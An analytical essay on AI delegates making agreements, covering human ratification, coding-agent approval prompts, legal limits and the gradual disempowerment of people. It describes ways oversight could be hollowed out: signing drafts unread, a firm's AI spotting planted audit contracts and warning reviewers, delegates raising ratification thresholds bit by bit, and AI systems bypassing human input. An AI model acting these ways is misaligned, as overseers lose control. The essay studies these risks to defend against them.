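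Security is an imperfect example of the keep-or-drop game because the pressure comes from attackers rather than from other defenders. If every bank agreed to keep human approval, criminals would still move at machine speed and all the banks would be worse off. Waiting harms a security team however fast its competitors are, so the team can have good reason to drop approval even if no competitor does. A purchasing department that misses a cheap batch of compressors loses it to a competing buyer, so the security evidence is little help in deciding what the department should do.

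### Coding tools

Anthropic's coding agent shows how quickly a default can change. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the agent's standard setting asked the user to approve every file change and shell command. In March 2026 the company previewed a mode in which an automated checker decides instead. It made the mode available to all users in July and the default for individual and team plans in August. In October Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

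Many users had given up the approval prompts before the company did. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started without them. No competing company had to force these users, since skipping the prompts saved them time. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, writes that human review becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or many run in parallel.

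Anthropic reports that team and enterprise customers who use the automated checker submit about 25 per cent more pull requests. If the checker caused that increase, rivals would notice it. But these customers chose to adopt it, and they may already have been more productive or keener on AI.

The change may also have made the work safer. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated checker. An AI model graded the harm, and the two groups may have been doing different work, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, this result and the testers' failure to catch most of the dangerous commands suggest that the approval prompts had already largely failed as a safeguard.

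Experienced users approve an agent's actions less often but interrupt it more, so they have not stopped supervising altogether. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the share of sessions without any approvals rose from about 20 per cent for new users to over 40 per cent for those with 750 sessions, while interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns. Among actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. That share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones, which is discouraging if complex tasks need a person most.

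Approving a finished pull request is closer to ratifying a contract than answering a permission prompt is, because a prompt covers only one step of the work. Engineers at Adobe and the robotics company Nuro still review finished pull requests, and Anthropic still advises users to check high-stakes changes themselves. But this later approval is also under pressure, as it was at the company He and colleagues studied.

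### Law, liability and customers

Law can keep a person in the process by imposing the same rule on every competitor. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means. There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can generally demand that a human intervene. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from refusing care as medically unnecessary unless a doctor or other qualified health professional makes the decision. An insurer that let software refuse care on its own would save time but break the law, much like the firm facing a liability cost in the game.

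The Californian rule covers only refusals, so insurers can still approve treatment automatically. A similar division might suit AI-made agreements, with a person deciding only on terms that could seriously hurt someone. But neither law guarantees careful review, because an overworked doctor can sign refusals as quickly as a programmer clicks through prompts.

Responsibility inside firms has a similar effect. In *Humans, agentic AI and the SOC*, Leehealey quotes the head of a security company as saying that accountability for security decisions "cannot be transferred". An analyst who must answer for a decision has a reason to keep making it. Accountability therefore favors keeping a named person in charge, but that person may prefer to answer for a policy rather than for each action under it.

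Customers can also slow the change. When Anthropic switched its default for individuals and teams, it kept the old setting for large companies to give their administrators time to review the new one. But it said from the start that it planned to make the new setting their default within about a month.

### The American and Chinese statement on nuclear weapons

Rivals sometimes affirm the same limit in public. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point, although nuclear arms talks between the two countries had stalled.

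The one-sentence statement doesn't define human control or provide for inspections or penalties. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented it as a basic principle to build on. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He did not predict further steps, and he had no assurance that the next administration would keep to the statement.

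It also leaves out the information a leader would use to decide. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged this a false alarm and didn't pass the warning on. Sunlight on clouds had set it off. If an AI system took over Petrov's job and the president still gave the order, both governments could say they had kept human control.

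Checking a stronger promise would be difficult. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare the problem with a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, but no comparable instrument can show whether an AI model will escalate a conflict. States have also failed for decades to agree on a formal way to verify the ban on biological weapons, partly because the relevant research also has peaceful uses, and software is even easier to hide.

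An unverifiable statement is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can help when each side wants to keep the limit as long as the other does. In the version of the game with insistent partners, it might raise each side's confidence above two-thirds. Nuclear weapons are probably closer to that version, because a machine's mistake could destroy both countries. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that rivals might each insist that the other keep people in control of its military systems. The statement is therefore encouraging about limits that rivals lose little by keeping, but it is much weaker evidence about markets where a firm could win business every day by quietly breaking its promise.

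### An agreement to keep ratification

If AI delegates become as good at making and policing agreements as Krier and ARIA hope, they could negotiate a commitment among rivals to keep human ratification, then monitor compliance. This is the optimists' best reply, because it uses the delegates' skill with agreements to solve a problem that AI creates.

People could ratify the agreement. It would last for years, so a month's wait would do little harm, and each board would have to approve it only once. Some boards might refuse, but the agreement could take effect once most of the market had joined. Amendments are a bigger danger. If members must ratify every contract above €10,000 but their delegates may adjust that figure, the delegates could raise it to €20,000, then €50,000, each time for a good commercial reason, until hardly any contract needed human ratification. To prevent this, the boards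 would have to ratify every change to the limit themselves.

The firms would also need legal advice, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals and a promise to make deals more slowly could look like a way to avoid competing. A government could remove this problem by imposing the rule itself, though firms in other countries might ignore it.

A monitor can only partly verify compliance. It can check that each contract carries a signature from a real person's security key and measure how long the draft was open on the signer's screen, but it can't tell whether the signer read it. A firm could leave each draft open for 12 minutes and then have someone sign it unread. Two delegates could also settle a deal informally and start to carry it out, so that the signature came too late to matter.

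Auditors could test the reviewers by planting bad contracts among the real ones, much as Anthropic planted a dangerous command. Suppose they plant 20, and a firm passes if its reviewers refuse at least ten. The chance of error would be less than one in a thousand both for failing a careful reviewer who catches 80 per cent and for passing one who catches 13.6 per cent, the rate among Anthropic's testers. This would be a much better test than counting signatures, provided that the firm's own AI could not recognise the planted contracts and warn the reviewer.

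The monitoring would also have to be fast. Suppose the two firms play the original game every month, and each values next month's payoff 10 per cent less than this month's. A firm that secretly drops approval gets 4 a month instead of 3 until its rival notices and does the same, and then both get 2. Cheating leaves the firm better off if it stays hidden for at least seven months, but not if the rival discovers it within six. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to break treaties on AI unless someone threatens force. In this game, the prospect of losing the other side's cooperation is enough to deter cheating if it would be discovered soon enough, and AI monitoring could help with that.

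A rival that never joined an agreement to require human approval could still sign contracts at machine speed. Members could refuse to trade with it unless a person signed its contracts, and they could check for that signature on every deal. If members made up enough of the rival's market, it would no longer profit from dropping human approval.

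## From dropped approvals to gradual disempowerment

Suppose agreements to keep human ratification fail, and most firms let their AI delegates sign without human approval. The firms would lose a check on bad terms, but people would still own the firms, buy from them and vote for the governments that regulate them. The larger worry is *gradual disempowerment*, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them.

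### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without people. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and a general has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does the work and the fighting, those reasons weaken even if everyone can still vote.

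The same applies to markets. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and pay for labour about 60 per cent. Most people can buy what they want because someone pays them to work. If AI took over most of that work, the money now paid to them would go elsewhere unless governments redistributed it, and firms would produce for whoever had it.

One of the paper's examples is the *rentier state*, a government that is funded by oil or similar income and can therefore ignore its citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But it still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to work, so it doesn't show how a state would behave if it needed neither their taxes nor their labor.

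Even if every AI system did what its owner asked, the economy as a whole could drift away from what people want. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction. Their case is theoretical, but they propose measures that would help to test it, such as the share of major corporate decisions made by AI and the amount AI systems spend unsupervised.

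### A narrower argument about approval

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind, but they do not discuss the ratification of agreements made by AI systems. An argument from dropped approvals to gradual disempowerment therefore has to combine their claims with others.

| Premise | Do Kulveit and colleagues claim it? |
|---|---|
| Approving agreements is one of the ways in which institutions depend on people | No. They discuss labour, voting and consumer choice |
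| Each removal of approval makes sense to whoever decides on it | Yes, about handing work and decisions to AI in general |
| People who stop approving lose skill, information and standing | Partly. They expect less investment in skills that AI may replace |
| Effects in one institution spread to others | Yes |
| Restoring approval becomes too costly | Partly. They call the loss of influence effectively irreversible |

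The conclusion that people lose influence they cannot get back depends on all five premises. If the premises were independent, someone who gave each an 80 per cent chance of being true would give all five together a 33 per cent chance. The combined figure should be somewhat higher because the premises are not fully independent, since lost skill is one reason why restoring approval is hard.

### Whether institutions depend on approval

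Requiring human approval makes a firm only weakly dependent on people, so it would be a poor substitute for the influence people now have through their work. The head of purchasing can refuse to sign a contract, much as workers can strike, and the refrigerator maker then gets no compressors from that supplier. But the firm needs workers to make anything at all, while it needs her signature only because of its own rules, which the board could change in an afternoon.

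People also keep other kinds of influence when they stop approving agreements. A refrigerator maker whose contracts nobody reads must still sell refrigerators, so if its customers want quieter ones, its AI delegates have to look for quieter compressors. This influence would fade if the firm began to earn most of its money by selling cooling equipment for data centres that AI systems ran and supplied. For now, approval matters most where people have no other easy way to object, as when a city contracts for water that residents can't buy from anyone else.

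### Sensible steps with a hidden cost

People give up approval for understandable reasons. The programmers who switched off their permission prompts, for example, did so to save time. But a sensible decision can still do damage if it has effects that the person making it isn't watching for.

Suppose the head of purchasing reads 1,000 small contracts for spare parts a year. Each review costs €25 in time and delay and prevents an average loss of €20, so the firm saves €5,000 a year by stopping the reviews. But reading small contracts is also how she keeps up with prices and suppliers. Once she stops, she catches 60 per cent of the errors in the firm's large contracts instead of 80 per cent. If those errors would cost €100,000 a year uncaught, the firm loses €20,000 more to them. Overall it is €15,000 a year worse off, even though the purchasing budget shows a saving.

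If her catch rate fell only to 78 per cent, the extra loss would be €2,000 and the firm would be right to stop. So whether many small removals add up to a large mistake depends mostly on how fast unused skills fade.

### A model of lost capacity

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how governments might lose the ability to question AI in a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. *Policy myopia* is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slower, larger dangers. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that rank information by how much attention it attracts make this habit worse. Officials have to react quickly, so governments come to see human deliberation as a harmful delay and bypass it. Analysts who could have challenged the AI's recommendations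 leave or move to emergency work, so the government has more reason to rely on AI in the next crisis. People still vote and officials still sign, but they no longer understand enough to object.

Sahoo expresses part of this as an equation. If C is the human capacity to contest AI decisions, then next year's capacity is

C × (1 − δD − α),

where D is the share of decisions left to AI, δ is the yearly loss from delegating, and α is the yearly loss when the remaining capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. If a government delegated everything, it would lose 17 per cent of its remaining capacity each year. About 16 per cent of the original would remain after ten years and 2 per cent after twenty. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years, or anywhere from 8 to 50 years if the loss rates are higher or lower. Common remedies, such as official registers for challenging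 AI decisions, delay it without preventing it.

Nothing in the equation can raise C, so any government in it that keeps delegating eventually loses its capacity, whatever positive rates one chooses. If training restored a tenth of the lost capacity each year and everything else stayed the same, capacity would settle at 37 per cent of its original level instead of approaching zero. That might be too little, but the result would depend on how much training governments paid for.

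Sahoo describes how approval could weaken through disuse, but the supporting evidence is too weak to show that it does. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and that the first figure was about 86 per cent of the federal budget. The 2007 budget was about $2.7 trillion, so $150 billion was less than 6 per cent of it. Even if the decline is real, it happened mostly before governments used much AI. One of the papers cited for the rate at which people lose unused skills is *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. Its subject is short-term memory, so it is an odd source for a claim about professional skills declining over decades.

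### What conversations with Claude reveal

Better data exist on how individuals defer to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025, for any that could lead a user to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that wasn't really hers, or act against her own values. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) carried a severe risk of false belief. Severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

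About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development. Signs that the harm had happened were uncommon. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users showed, by their actions or otherwise, that they had adopted false beliefs. In 0.018 per cent (roughly 270 in the sample), there were signs that users had acted against their own values.

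Many of those 270 look much like nominal approval. Users had Claude write messages to partners or relatives, sent them with little or no change, and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They could read each message before choosing to send it.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether people started deferring more or different people started leaving ratings. Users gave the risky conversations better ratings than average, but rated conversations poorly when they had come to regret an action. So a principal's satisfaction when she approves something is a poor guide to whether she should have approved it.

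The study has important limits. It covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it misses anyone who regretted Claude's advice and never came back to say so. The classifier's ratings were within one step of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-step scale. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Above all, the study doesn't cover institutions or contracts and doesn't measure whether people lose skills.

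Sharma and colleagues also argue that losing a skill does not always disempower people. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars can still go where she wants if she has GPS. By the same reasoning, it hardly matters if the head of purchasing forgets how to calculate expected sales, since software can do it, but it matters a great deal if she can no longer tell whether a contract is good for her firm.

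### How the effects spread

Approval delays add up along a chain of firms, so every firm that drops human approval puts more pressure on the others. Suppose an order passes through five firms. Each takes two days to approve its part, and their AI delegates negotiate in minutes, so the order takes ten days. If one firm drops approval, the order takes eight days, a saving of a fifth. Once four have dropped it, the order takes two days, nearly all of it spent waiting for one person at the last firm. That firm is no slower than it was at the start, but its partners now have a much stronger reason to replace it, because without its approval step the order would take minutes.

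Kulveit and colleagues quote a similar scenario from Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. In it, automated companies close deals faster by preferring to trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that has no commercial reason to protect people.

The effects are less certain to spread from business to the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco firms did for decades. Government support for people whose jobs AI has taken can also make them vulnerable, because they depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes.

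But the public can also restrain an industry. Governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and restricted advertising, and smoking fell in many countries. Doctors, juries and voters brought this about. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these groups succeeded because governments still needed people like them. Nobody has yet seen a society whose government doesn't need such people, so we can't tell from history whether that reply is right.

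### What it costs to bring approval back

Institutions sometimes take back work they have handed over. In 2008 Transport for London took over maintenance of most Underground lines after Metronet, the private contractor responsible, collapsed. This was expensive but possible, partly because Metronet's engineers could carry on under a new employer. A firm that takes its contracting back from an AI delegate inherits no experienced staff, so it has to either train people while the delegate keeps working or stop signing contracts.

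AI could reduce some of that difficulty. If the delegate kept good records, a new head of purchasing could learn in a few days what the firm had promised to whom, and she could practise on old contracts whose results were known. Getting others to accept her refusals might take longer. The sales department would have planned around instant contracts and would ask why she was rejecting terms that the delegate had handled well for years.

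Restoring human approval seems manageable for a single firm with a few dozen suppliers. The claim that approval becomes too difficult to restore is more plausible for large systems in which many organisations have built their plans around each other's automatic contracts.

### Objections and replies

AI systems that faithfully served their principals could warn them before they lost control. The refrigerator maker's owners could ask their AI system whether they would lose control of the firm within ten years if they dropped approval. If the answer was yes, they would keep approval out of self-interest, even without an agreement with rivals. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates as a partial remedy, because such delegates could represent people's interests while keeping up with the competition.

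A warning does not remove the competition, however. Suppose one firm tells its AI to grow the business as fast as possible, and another adds the condition that people must stay in charge. If the condition lowers growth from 10 to 7 per cent a year, the second firm is 42 per cent smaller than the first after 20 years. If it causes only a single setback of 3 per cent, the second firm is 3 per cent smaller after 20 years. Requiring human approval of every urgent deal could reduce growth every year. If the owners only insist on deciding what happens to the profits and on being able to change the AI's instructions, the effect could be closer to a single setback, since the AI can compete just as hard in the meantime. This is a good reply to the claim that competition must remove all human control, though it gives up human approval of each agreement.

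The owners also have to ask about control. A board that wants to hear only how to grow faster will get excellent advice about growth and may get none about control. An AI adviser could raise the subject unprompted, but a board that finds this annoying may switch to an adviser that doesn't.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that humans were ever in control. He also sees no good reason to expect AI systems to collude against people, and thinks "checks and balances forever" is more likely. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these objections and replies that the thesis doesn't require collusion. People have had influence because institutions that failed them too badly broke down, and they can lose that influence without any conspiracy. Cowen is right that no one person ever controlled the price of copper. But competition among AI systems does little to protect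 human approval, because two rival refrigerator makers have more reason to drop it than a monopoly does.

Mowshowitz also expects owners to let their AI systems pursue goals independently, because he thinks anyone who keeps tighter control will lose. This seems too strong. An owner gains by letting an AI system act quickly, but she gains nothing if it stops working for her, so she has good reason to keep the power to replace it.

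For this reason, some critics think the danger is more likely to be that a few people hold power than that no one does. AI-run companies would still have shareholders, who could vote out managers and collect the profits. If AI systems stay obedient and the law doesn't let them own property, this concentration of power seems more likely than a complete loss of human control. It may be little better for everyone else, but it calls for different remedies, such as wider share ownership or stronger competition law.

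Ratification would do almost nothing about concentrated power. It protects principals, the people for whom AI systems make agreements, and someone with nothing to trade is not a principal in any agreement. If five people owned most of the economy and carefully read every contract, they would meet the requirement of human approval while everyone else lost influence.

### Telling delegation from disempowerment

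People let doctors, pilots and accountants decide things for them without losing control of their lives. One can tell whether a principal has only delegated a task by asking whether she can withdraw the authority, what she would lose by doing so, and whether she would know when to do it.

An investor has £50,000 in an index fund, which buys shares in hundreds of companies according to a fixed rule. She approves none of the purchases, but she can sell within a day or so, usually at a small cost apart from tax. The fund publishes its price and holdings, so she can easily check whether it is following the index. She has delegated the management of her savings and can take it back. She has less control over the companies themselves, because the fund's manager normally casts the votes that come with the shares. Selling her stake in the fund would get her money out but would not give her a say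 in how those companies behave.

Suppose an official signs 400 AI-drafted decisions on welfare benefits in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. She can legally refuse any of them, but each time she does, she must spend an hour writing her reasons while the queue grows and her manager asks why she is slower than her colleagues. She also sees only the draft, so she rarely knows which to refuse. If 2 per cent of the decisions are wrong and she notices as small a share of them as Anthropic's testers did, she stops about one of the eight bad decisions that day.

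Her nominal approval can do more harm than openly letting the AI decide. An applicant who loses benefits is told that a person considered the case, and the government sees no need for another check. Sahoo calls a related effect "legitimacy laundering", in which people accept decisions because they can formally object, even though objections almost never change the outcome. Mowshowitz asks what use oversight is when the overseers don't understand what is happening and expect to lose their jobs if they slow it down. A law that requires a human signature could therefore leave the public with less control than one that lets the AI decide but gives every applicant a quick appeal to someone with time to consider it.

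A city could lose control even if its council fully understood its legal powers. Suppose AI delegates have made 5,000 contracts for the city's electricity, buses, water, repairs and waste collection, and the council can end any of them with 90 days' notice. Each contract sets its prices or timetable by reference to others, so ending one disturbs three more, and each of those disturbs another three. If none of these overlap, cancelling one contract affects 40 within three steps and 1,093 within six, counting the cancelled contract.

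Replacing all 5,000 by hand would take 100 employees about five years, assuming each took 22 working days, as the compressor contract did. The council could use a different AI system to replace them within days, which would protect the council against a bad AI supplier. But authority would pass from one AI system to another, and the council would be no closer to running the city itself.

It might not notice the need anyway. Imagine that the bus contracts adjust to demand every three months, and that each adjustment cuts the same suburb's services by 1 per cent, which is too little for anyone to review. After ten years, the suburb has lost a third of its buses, and some residents have bought cars, which the delegates read as lower demand. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that states could develop systems that bypass human input, treating it as a source of error or delay. If the parks department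 still insisted on reading its contracts, delegates might learn to give the work to departments that didn't.

Sahoo proposes deliberate inefficiency, with protected budgets for human expertise and some important decisions that people must make themselves. The city could employ ten people to negotiate 100 contracts a year, or 2 per cent of the total, without AI. If they cost €70,000 each and the contracts are worth €500 million a year, preserving the skill would cost 0.14 per cent of that amount. The low cost matters because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, the more value a rule sacrifices, the more reason people have to evade it. They therefore regard compulsory oversight as mostly a stopgap. The council could also limit how many other contracts each contract may refer to, and practise running one district by hand for a week each year.

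### Handing over on purpose

The city could also reach this position deliberately, by voting to let AI run its services permanently. People might lose just as much control, but they would have ratified the transfer itself, knowing what they were giving up. Any objection would have to be to the decision, for example that voters didn't understand it or had no right to make it for others. A council can hardly consent for residents not yet born, and an AI company that handed its safety decisions to its models could not consent for the public.

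Mowshowitz discusses proposals to pass control of the future to AI on purpose. He has yet to see one that people would have much chance of surviving, and he thinks the prospects are especially bad if the loss of control is unintentional.

Voters who deliberately hand over authority could limit the grant to ten years, after which it would lapse unless they renewed it. If they did nothing, power would return to people, whereas under a veto window doing nothing lets the AI's decision stand. But by then, the officials who would have to take over might never have planned a bus network. The AI system that ran the city would probably also write the advice on whether to renew its authority. Reviewing its proposals would keep the officials informed, but making a timetable that works is harder than judging one. So the city would still need its ten people negotiating contracts by hand, even if every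 resident had voted for the handover.
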